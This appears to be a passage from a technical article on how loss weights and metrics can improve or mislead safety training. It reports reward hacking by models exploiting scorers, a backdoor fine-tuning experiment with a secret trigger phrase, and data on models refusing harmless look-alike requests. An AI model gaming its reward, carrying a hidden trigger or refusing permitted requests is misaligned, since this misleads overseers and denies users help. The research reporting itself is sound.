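A cost difference of 2 corresponds to 88% of judgments rating the higher-cost answer as worse, and a difference of 4 to 98%. Cost therefore measures how reliably people agree about which answer is worse, which may differ from how much worse it is. People might agree equally often that bomb instructions are worse than an insult and that an insult is worse than a greeting. The cost model could then assign both pairs the same cost difference, even though the bomb instructions could kill someone.

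### Limits on the worst answers

An average can also hide rare, severe harm. Suppose two models each give 100 answers. Every answer from the first has a harm of 1. The second gives 99 harmless answers and one with a harm of 100. The average harm is 1 for both, so any limit on the average accepts both or rejects both. But the average over the worst five answers is 1 for the first model and 20 for the second.

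The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over a fixed share of the worst outcomes. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a risk-averse version of RLHF that maximizes the average reward over the worst answers instead of all answers. This is a weighted objective whose weights change during training. If the worst share is 5%, each answer in it has a weight of 20 and every other answer has a weight of zero. Because so few answers contribute, the training signal is noisier, much as it was when pneumonia cases had 99 times the weight of the others.

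Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole range of costs with that of a reference model, which is the model before reinforcement learning. They sort the costs of each model's answers and compare them position by position, such as median with median and 99th percentile with 99th percentile. Their constraint requires a minimum total improvement:

improvement = Σ wᵢ × max(0, reference costᵢ − new costᵢ)

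The weights wᵢ add up to 1. If they are equal, every position counts the same, and if only the highest costs get weight, the formula targets CVaR. Other choices weight the highest costs more but still count the rest.

The constraint can be satisfied even when the most harmful answers get much worse, because its formula ignores positions where the new model is worse. If the new model lowers costs by 11 at 95% of positions and raises them by 20 at the worst 5%, the formula with equal weights gives an improvement of 10.45, which satisfies the limit of 10 that Chittepu and colleagues used. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee holds only if no position gets worse, and say that this problem typically almost disappears by the end of training.

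The researchers tested several weightings on Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, and trained each version three times. Before reinforcement learning, the cost model judged 55% of Qwen's answers safe. In the last two columns, GPT-4o mini compared each version's answers with those of Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training.

| Training method | Safe answers, by the cost model | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
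|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | | |
| Equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Exponentially rising weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| CVaR weights | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |

The CVaR version had lower costs than Safe RLHF among its worst answers, but its average cost was higher and its answers scored lower for helpfulness under the reward model. A developer who considers rare, severely harmful answers much worse than common, mildly harmful ones might accept this trade-off.

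However, the cost model that judged these answers had also guided the training, so HarmBench is the more independent test. There, the CVaR version showed no clear advantage, because its results varied by seven or eight percentage points between runs. Exponentially rising weights did better. But even HarmBench doesn't test the main claim directly, because GPT-4o mini only chose the less harmful answer in each pair, so making an insult slightly less harmful counts as much as preventing dangerous instructions.

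HC-RLHF, an earlier method from 2025, addresses a different uncertainty, which is that the measured average cost may be lower than the true average by chance. It therefore requires high confidence that the true average is within the limit. It would still accept both models in the example with 100 answers if there were enough data to show that each average was within the limit.

### Strengthening regularization when data look harmful

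A finished model can also become less safe when someone fine-tunes it on new examples. Supervised losses can include a safety term to prevent this or to improve safety in the first place. For instance, *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) adds a term that moves a model away from its own unsafe answers, using a penalty based on their meaning.

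Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, instead use a regularization term that keeps the model close to its original behavior, with a weight that changes from batch to batch:

loss = (1 − β) × cross-entropy + β × distance from the original model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. The weight β depends on a risk signal s between 0 and 1:

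β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) × s

The signal comes either from a language model that judges answers or from a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations before it starts to answer. With β limited to between 0.1 and 0.9, for example, the weight on cross-entropy would fall from 0.9 for a harmless batch to 0.1 for a clearly harmful one. Dangerous examples count for less in this term because their training answers are themselves harmful. This is the opposite of air traffic control, where altitudes are weighted more heavily.

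Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five models for 20 epochs on 300 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers to such requests before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Before | Plain fine-tuning | Fixed β | Adaptive β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4% | 97.3% | 5.3% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3% | 96.9% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.0% | 96.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
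| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 96.9% | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.7% | 96.9% | 14.0% | 9.1% |

Even with a fixed weight, the regularization term prevented most of the damage. This test also can't show much benefit from adapting the weight, because every training example was harmful. The risk signal should have been high in nearly every batch, keeping β nearly constant. A larger fixed β might have worked just as well.

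Another test in the paper fine-tuned models on 300 examples. Half paired a harmful request with a refusal, and the other half added a secret trigger phrase to the request and gave a harmful answer. After plain fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B answered harmfully 91.7% of the time when the trigger was present. Fixed regularization reduced this to 21.0% and adaptive regularization to 3.7%. Adaptive regularization had the lowest rate for all five models, which is better evidence that changing the weight helps.

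The same test also shows a disadvantage of adaptive regularization. Without the trigger, Qwen2.5-3B answered harmfully 18.9% of the time before fine-tuning. The rate fell to 2.7% after plain fine-tuning, which included 150 refusals, and to 2.0% with fixed regularization, but only to 12.7% with adaptive regularization. Staying close to the original model seems to have prevented the fine-tuned model from learning both the refusals and the harmful answers. A risk signal that responds to harmful requests would produce this effect, because the requests were harmful in both halves of the data.

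### Making rare failures predictable

Developers usually test a model on far fewer prompts than it will receive in use, so they may never see its worst failures. In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) train models so that developers can forecast such failures from a small test.

A 2025 forecasting method by Jones and colleagues gives each prompt a risk score and extrapolates from the highest scores. If one in ten test prompts scores above 2 and one in 100 scores above 3, the method predicts that one in 1,000 will score above 4 and one in 10,000 above 5. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of these frequencies and extends the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

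The forecast can fail badly if a rare type of prompt is missing from the test. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, an especially dangerous type made up about 0.15% of cases. A test set of 100 would contain none of them about 86% of the time, but a deployment set of 2,000 would contain about three on average. If the test set contained none, the line would reflect only ordinary failures and underestimate the worst one.

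Their forecastability loss measures the error of the forecast:

loss = Σ wⱼ × (predicted score at rank j − actual score at rank j)²

Rank 1 is the worst case in the deployment set, rank 2 the next worst, and so on. The weights wⱼ represent different sizes of deployment, not severity. The risk scores depend smoothly on the model's parameters, so training can reduce this loss by gradient descent.

Reducing the loss makes failures easier to predict, but doesn't necessarily make them rarer. If the forecast for the worst case is too low, training can close the gap by lowering the actual risk or by raising the risk of other cases, which raises the forecast. In an illustrative run, Schwarzer and Niekum trained a language model to keep a password secret and let training close the gap either way. Before training, the forecast chance of the worst prompt revealing the password was 35%, and the actual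 chance was 93%. Training made the forecast very accurate but the model less safe, raising the forecast to 97.8% and the actual chance to 98.3%.

The main experiments therefore discard any part of the gradient that would raise the risk on a particular case. Training can then correct an underestimate only by making the actual failures less likely. But once the forecast is accurate, training on this loss does not reduce risk any further. A model that fails often can have a loss near zero if the pattern of its failures fits the line.

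Schwarzer and Niekum compared the forecastability loss with training that directly minimizes risk. On the password task, with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, both methods lowered the worst-case chance of revealing held-out passwords by about 40 orders of magnitude. The forecastability loss reduced forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 20 for direct risk minimization, and changed the model's behavior on ordinary conversations less than one-hundredth as much.

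In the other experiment, a program navigated a small grid while avoiding traps. The two losses improved the forecast about equally, by factors of 14 and 15. After a simple correction to the forecasts, the factors were 52 for the forecastability loss and 26 for direct minimization. Forecastability training also reduced the worst-case drop in performance by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for direct minimization.

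A better forecast could help a developer decide whether a model is safe enough to release. But it would still depend on the model receiving the same mix of prompts after release as was used to make the forecast. Both experiments used artificial mixtures with one known type of rare failure, so they don't show how well the method handles failures that arise naturally.

### Losses for classifiers that screen answers

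Developers can also stop a harmful answer while the model is writing it. A screening classifier scores the answer so far after each token, and the system stops the answer if a score crosses a threshold. A classifier that is accurate on individual tokens can still stop many harmless answers. If it wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000, and these errors are independent, it will stop 4.9% of harmless answers that are 500 tokens long. Errors on neighboring tokens tend to occur together, so the real share would probably be lower.

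*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a rule that waits for k harmful tokens before stopping an answer. In the same example, waiting for two reduces the share of harmless answers stopped to 0.12%. But with a higher k, more harmful text gets through before the rule acts, and it may miss short harmful passages altogether.

Training has a related problem, because the labels usually cover whole exchanges while the classifier scores each token. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) points out this mismatch. Suppose two answers start with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. A loss averaged over tokens trains the classifier to score the shared paragraph as harmful in one answer and harmless in the other, so the score that minimizes the loss is 0.5.

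Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a loss that Anthropic designed for this stopping rule. Their classifier is a linear probe, a simple formula that computes a score from the language model's internal activations. They average the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token can't trigger a flag, and then weight the loss at each position t by

wₜ = e^(zₜ/τ) / Σ e^(zₛ/τ)

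Here zₜ is the averaged score before conversion to a probability, and the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange. The temperature τ, set to 1 in the paper, controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the highest scores.

A harmless answer might have 99 positions with a score of −5 and one with a score of 3, which corresponds to a 95% probability of harm. The plain average loss is only 0.04, because it averages the one mistake with 99 correct positions. The weighted loss is 2.95, about 80 times as high, because the wrong position has 97% of the weight. The higher loss matches the consequences in use, where that one score would stop the answer.

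In a harmful answer, the weights let the classifier treat a harmless opening as harmless. If the first 50 positions have a score of −5 and the next 50 have a score of 3, the average loss is 2.53 but the weighted loss is 0.05. But the classifier can't avoid the loss by giving every position a low score. If every score is −5, the weights are equal and the loss is about 5.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the change on about 7,000 attempts by human testers to obtain dangerous information. They set every classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The version with neither the smoothing nor the new weights let the most attacks through, adding either one reduced that number, and adding both reduced it most. The best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. This comparison isolates the effect of the loss better than OpenAI's isolates the effect of severity, because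 it tests each change separately at the same refusal rate. Training still differs slightly from deployment, because it uses a plain 16-token average, while the deployed probe uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight.

The refusal rate in deployment is weaker evidence about the loss. Anthropic's complete system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% in an earlier paper. But in the newer paper, the previous generation of the system flagged 0.073%, and a version without the probe flagged 0.036%. The full system combines the probe with a separate classifier, so these rates don't isolate the effect of the new loss.

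Other losses match different stopping rules. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* replaces the weights with an average over several of the highest-scoring windows, so that one suspicious passage is not enough. *TRACE* (2026) estimates a small risk qₜ at each token and combines these risks into

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₜ)

The system can stop the answer when the cumulative risk crosses a threshold, and the loss uses the cumulative risk at the end of the answer, so training and deployment use the same quantity. But cumulative risk can never fall, so it depends heavily on the answer's length. A risk of 0.001 per token compounds to 63% after 1,000 tokens, so a classifier trained on short answers might stop long harmless ones.

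Long texts cause the opposite problem when a classifier averages its scores across tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied probes that Google DeepMind uses to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Suppose a prompt has 100 suspicious tokens that each score 5, and every other token scores −1. If the prompt has 200 tokens, the average is 2, but if it has 10,000, the average is −0.94 and the probe misses the attack. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed probes that use the highest score, or the highest average over a short window.

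They trained the probes with plain cross-entropy and considered how harmful each kind of error is only when they set the threshold. They chose the threshold that minimized a weighted sum of the false alarm and miss rates, with more weight on false alarms. This is reasonable even if a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm, because most users are harmless. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack and missing it is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, raising the false alarm rate by one percentage point does ten times as much harm as raising the miss rate by the same amount.

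## When the score improves and safety does not

A matched loss makes a system safer only if a better score means less harm. A metric may track harm well when developers choose it and less well after they train on it, because training favors any change that raises the score. This is Goodhart's law, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) states as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

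A system's score can improve without the system becoming safer, for four reasons. The metric may leave out something that matters, or its weights may be wrong. Higher recall may bring so many false alarms that people stop responding to alarms. And once developers have trained on a metric, it no longer gives them an independent check.

### What the metric leaves out

An early case comes from machine translation, where BLEU scores a translation by how many of its words and short phrases also appear in a human reference translation. It doesn't measure whether a different wording is just as good. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes how Google trained models with plain cross-entropy and then used reinforcement learning to raise their BLEU scores. People who knew both languages rated the English-to-French results from 0 to 6.

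| System | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system, cross-entropy only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system, then trained on BLEU | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | | 4.82 |

Between the first two systems, BLEU rose by 3.35 points and the rating rose by 0.59. At that rate, the next 0.81 points of BLEU should have raised the rating by about 0.14, but the rating fell by 0.02. The Google team suggested that 500 sentences might be too few, that people might not notice so small a change in BLEU, or that BLEU might not match what people value. If the difference between two ratings of the same sentence has a standard deviation of 1, the average difference over 500 sentences has a margin of error of about 0.09, which would make a true gain of 0.14 unlikely. The team left BLEU training out of its later experiments on production data.

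A falling score can be just as misleading, because it can lead a developer to reject an improvement. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) trained translation models on BLEURT, a metric that is itself a trained model. For German to English, BLEURT rose from 0.167 to 0.195, while BLEU fell from 30.2 to 28.9. Human raters found that the new translations left out less of the meaning, although the results for overall adequacy were uneven.

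AR-Geo, the air traffic score that collapses when a model misses an important field, has no penalty for naming extra actions. Chang and colleagues give an action a score of zero if the model fails to name it, but a model could avoid these zeros by listing all eight types of action for every instruction. Strict recovery, which requires exactly the right actions, would then drop to zero. Reinforcement learning with AR-Geo as the reward might well teach a model to do this, but weighted cross-entropy wouldn't, because it trains on correct answers.

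### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as a system optimizes an imperfect score more and more strongly. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models, with between three million and three billion parameters, on the large model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimized answers against a proxy and scored the results with the large model, treating its score as the true reward.

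One method they used was best-of-n, in which a system writes n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The other was reinforcement learning. In both cases they measured how far the system had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Two formulas fit the results:

true reward with best-of-n = d × (α − βd)

true reward with reinforcement learning = d × (α − β ln d)

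α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / (2β). For best-of-n, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n, so we can calculate the curve for any number of answers, n. The next table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Answers to choose from | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
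| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 10,000,000 | 3.89 | 0.86 |

The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score cannot detect the peak. But the law as usually worded is too strong, because the measure remains useful for the first part of the curve.

Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. The share of any gain in the proxy that is real is then

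variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of each gain is real, so the true reward rises by less than the proxy score but never falls. AR-Geo's correlation with controllers' ratings was 0.68, so under this model about 46% of a gain would be real when developers pick the outputs with the highest scores. The true reward can fall only if the proxy has worse errors than the model assumes, such as badly overrating unusual answers.

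More data make the proxy harder to exploit. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and that larger training sets led to higher true rewards. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, looked for the exact relation, using a judge with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that

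best attainable gain ∝ √min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the developer allows. For their smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak reward, though ln M alone explained 99.0%. The returns are very poor either way. Doubling √(ln M) from a start of 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion of them.

Safety-critical fields rarely have expert judgments at even the smaller of these scales. Chang and colleagues had controllers rate 200 outputs, which was enough to compare metrics but probably far too few to train a reward model that can withstand strong optimization.

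The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same kind of curve fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, and that correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline. All three studies used a language model as the judge, so the size of the effect with human judges is uncertain.

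### Reward hacking

Systems that can run programs and edit files have more ways to raise a score without doing the work. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines reward hacking as improving a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts instead of improving the intended outcome. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave models tasks that offered such shortcuts. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at 88.5% of the tasks, so a high score did not require cheating.

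The related model DeepSeek-V3, which had less reinforcement learning, had an exploit rate of 0.6%. That suggests reinforcement learning can encourage the behavior, but it is one comparison within one model family. Exploit rates also don't carry over well from one test to another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games and found that a model's tendency to exploit one kind of loophole did not predict what it did with another.

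The behavior has also appeared outside benchmarks built to detect it. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a July security incident seemed driven mainly by understanding how their evaluation's scorer worked.

### When the weights are wrong

A metric can include every field and still value them wrongly. Suppose that altitudes and conditions are equally common. Model A misses 2% of altitudes and 40% of conditions, while model B misses 6% of altitudes and 30% of conditions. With Chang and colleagues' weights of 1.0 for altitudes and 0.5 for conditions, the weighted misses are

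model A: 1.0 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.22

model B: 1.0 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.21

Model B looks slightly safer. But if a lost condition does only 0.3 times as much harm as a lost altitude, model A's total is 0.14 and model B's is 0.15, so model A is safer. The order changes at a weight of 0.4, which is well within the range of disagreement among controllers.

If the loss and the metric take their weights from the same survey, any mistake in the survey affects both. Training then moves the model towards what the mistaken weights favour, and the score improves without revealing the error. Weights may also be reasonable but emphasise the wrong mistakes, as in the readback task, where Llama 3.1 8B underrated faulty readbacks more often after training than before.

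### False alarms that people learn to ignore

Consider a monitor that checks 10,000 cases, of which 10 are dangerous. Retraining with a heavy weight on dangerous cases has these effects:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases found | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| False alarms | 20 | 400 |
| Recall | 60% | 90% |
| Precision | 23% | 2.2% |
| Average of the two classes' accuracies | 0.80 | 0.93 |

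A developer who judges the monitor by recall, or by average accuracy across the two classes, would report a large improvement. But the staff would get 409 alarms instead of 26, and about 98% of the 409 would be false.

Each additional dangerous case caught adds about 127 false alarms. The change isn't worth making if a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, but it looks worthwhile if a missed case is 200 times as bad. This calculation assumes that people respond to each alarm the same way no matter how many there are.

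Alarm fatigue is the tendency of people who receive many false alarms to respond more slowly or not at all. Suppose staff act on 95% of alarms before the change and 50% afterwards. They would then deal with 4.5 of the 10 dangerous cases instead of 5.7, so the new monitor would protect fewer people despite its much higher recall. The same is true whenever the response rate falls by more than a third.

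A fixed weight on false alarms can't represent this, because the harm of each one depends on how many others there are. A limit on the total number of alarms fits the problem better. The developer would set the limit at what staff can handle, then maximize recall within it. None of the trials of weighted losses in air traffic control, medicine or driving measured how people responded to alarms, so the response rates here are only an illustration.

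Test sets in which errors are common can hide the problem. In Chang and colleagues' readback test, 700 of the 1,000 readbacks contain an error. The fine-tuned Llama model's published scores are consistent with it catching 652 of the 700 faulty readbacks and raising eight false alarms on the 300 correct ones, which would give a precision of 99%. If only one readback in 100 were faulty in use, the same error rates would give about 93 true alarms and 264 false ones in 10,000 readbacks, for a precision of 26%. Chang and colleagues warn against using their test to estimate how often errors occur in live traffic.

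### Excessive refusal

Language models have a similar problem when safety training makes them refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests with safe answers. They varied the form of the safe answers, then tested how often each model complied with harmful requests and with harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about how to blow up a balloon. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

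| Safe answers used in training | Complied with harmful requests | Complied with harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal, then the reasons | 2% | 39–41% |
| A refusal only | 2–3% | 44–48% |
| The reasons only | 2–6% | 60–71% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 4–5% | 72–80% |

The first version is the best if we count only compliance with harmful requests, but it fails to help with about 60% of the harmless look-alikes. The other versions are far more useful and comply with only slightly more harmful requests. The test counts partial refusals as failures and uses only requests that sound dangerous, so refusals would be much rarer in everyday use.

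Kim and Kim attribute the difference to the stock refusal sentence, which teaches models to react to surface features such as the words "blow up". All the versions used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so the content of the training answers mattered a great deal even without changing the loss weights.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains why training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it refuse harmless ones too. After fine-tuning on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B both refused more than 90% of harmful requests, but they also refused more than 20% of harmless requests that looked similar. The two rates rose together during training. A training step on one request changes the answer to another roughly in proportion to how similar their gradients are, and in these models a question about killing a Python process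 (a running computer program) has a gradient similar to that of a question about killing a person.

A heavier weight on a harmful example multiplies the whole update from that example, including the part that affects similar harmless requests, so refusals of both harmful and harmless requests should rise faster. Lu and colleagues instead add an earlier stage of training that pushes the model's internal representations of the two kinds of request apart. They report that this reduces excessive refusal while preserving most of the safety gain. OpenAI's safe-completions training rewards helpful answers within safe limits, which avoids part of the problem by giving the model an alternative to refusing.

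### When the metric is also the target

Even a good metric becomes weaker evidence once developers have trained on it or used it to choose outputs. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) tested this with minimum Bayes risk decoding, which samples several translations and keeps the one with the best expected score. Systems scored higher on whichever metric they had used to choose, sometimes by more than a point on COMET, a learned metric. When systems used a learned metric to choose, their scores on metrics that count matching words always fell. Using a language model as the judge likewise raised the scores that model gave but lowered scores on all the specialized translation metrics.

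Optimizing for a score at one level may also improve results only at that level. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) studied systems that mark errors in translations. Choosing outputs with a sentence-level score significantly improved sentence-level results, but did not consistently improve results for whole translation systems or individual errors.

In air traffic control, AR-Geo and the weighted loss both draw on the controllers' view that some fields matter more than others. The weighted model's higher AR-Geo is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same score from a model trained without those weights. Ordinary F1 also rose, but it uses the same strict rule for matching phrases, so it isn't an independent check. A model that got better at dividing a heading phrase would score higher on both, even if the controller received the same information.

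The controllers' ratings are inconclusive because the correlation of 0.68 applies to one set of 200 outputs, and Chang and colleagues don't state which models produced them. Among models not trained on the task, a higher AR-Geo may mostly reflect better understanding of the instruction. Training could raise the score in other ways, which might weaken the correlation.

### Every loss stands for some goal

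Despite these failures, leaving the loss unweighted is also a judgment about consequences. It treats all errors as equally serious, which is a poor judgment, since controllers rated an altitude error more than twice as severe as a speed error. Weighted and unweighted losses are both proxies for safety, and the better choice is the one that leads to less harm after heavy optimization.

Proxies differ in how easily a model can exploit them. Plain cross-entropy is hard to exploit because its average is lowest when the model's probabilities are accurate. Class weights shift the probabilities that minimize the loss by a known amount, but the loss remains hard to exploit. The main risks of weighting are choosing the wrong weights and causing false alarms. A learned reward model is much easier to exploit because it can badly overrate answers unlike those it was trained on, and reinforcement learning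 tends to find such answers.

Judgments about consequences don't have to go into the loss. Autor and colleagues distinguish two kinds of alignment. A loss achieves internal alignment if training on it produces the model that does best on that loss. It achieves external alignment if the model, combined with a decision rule, gives people the best results by their own standards. An unweighted loss can achieve external alignment because the decision rule can supply the weights.

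Putting the judgment about consequences in a threshold also leaves little room for exploiting flaws in the metric, because a threshold is a single number, while training can adjust billions of parameters. The threshold can still produce too many false alarms, but staff can see the number and change it. Generated text has no single threshold, so the case for putting consequences into training is stronger, and so is the need for independent checks.

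### Checks on a better score

The evidence for the following checks is that each has exposed, or could have exposed, a particular failure. None of these studies tested whether developers who use the checks end up with safer systems.

The simplest check is to score the model on metrics kept out of training, which should differ in kind from the metric that developers optimize. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, learned metrics usually agreed even when word-matching metrics got worse, so checking one learned metric with another might reveal nothing. For air traffic control, a suitable check would be whether the right number appears anywhere in the output, regardless of how the model divides the phrase.

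OpenAI stated in September 2026 that during reinforcement learning, its automated graders do not see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If graders rewarded reasoning that looked harmless, a model might learn to write such reasoning without changing what it does. Hiding the reasoning from graders helps preserve it as evidence, although other parts of training could still affect it.

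If a team trains 20 versions and keeps the one with the best held-out score, it has optimized that score, which is no longer an independent check even if the metric never enters the loss. GPT-5.4's AR-Geo had a standard error of about 0.019 on 500 instructions. With independent errors of that size, the best of 20 equally good versions would score about 0.035 above average by chance. CARE-Drive showed the danger with far fewer versions, since extra safety penalties raised its score on a small validation set but not on the full test. Teams therefore need a final test set that they use only once.

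Experts can catch what automatic metrics miss if they rate the trained model's own outputs. Google's raters did this for translation, and their ratings changed what the team did next. In air traffic control, controllers could compare outputs from the weighted and unweighted models without knowing which was which. They should see a random sample as well as the cases where the metrics disagree, because those cases alone can't show how often problems occur.

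Reporting precision with recall would have immediately shown the problem with the monitor that raised 400 false alarms. Developers should calculate precision at the rate of dangerous cases expected in use, rather than the rate in the test set. Comparing recall at a fixed false alarm rate is often clearest, and Anthropic did this for the classifiers that screen its models' answers. The equivalent for language models is to report how often they refuse harmless requests as well as how often they comply with harmful ones. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* similarly reports how often a model wins without exploiting a loophole, along with how often it exploits one.

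Rescoring models with different weights shows whether a conclusion depends on a disputed judgment. In the comparison of models A and B, the developer would report that the ranking changes at a condition weight of 0.4, and controllers could then discuss whether the real value is higher or lower. Chang and colleagues found little effect from changing their weights by 20%, but they tested only models without fine-tuning. They didn't rescore the weighted and unweighted versions of Qwen3-8B, where the choice of weights could matter more.

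The choice of required fields also needs testing. Qwen-Plus and GPT-4o mini had almost the same AR-Geo when conditions were required, at 0.343 and 0.338, but GPT-4o mini led by 0.589 to 0.481 when conditions were optional. For a developer choosing between these two models, knowing how much conditions matter is far more important than knowing whether a runway should have a weight of 0.8 or 1.0.

Simulation gets closer to the safety goal because it measures what happens after an error. When Liao and colleagues weighted the near side of objects more heavily, the ordinary detection score fell slightly, but so did the rate of simulated collisions. A detection test alone would have missed the drop in collisions. However, the simulated traffic and people have to react realistically. An air traffic simulation would need pilots who read instructions back and controllers who sometimes overlook a mistake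 or ignore an alarm.

Accidents are too rare to be the only measure of safety once a system is in use. If a system handles n instructions without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million instructions without an accident. Developers can learn sooner from more common events, such as corrected readbacks, aircraft that come too close together, and alarms that controllers dismiss. Chang and colleagues also recommend human review, independent cross-checks, monitoring during use, and letting models decline to answer when they are unsure.
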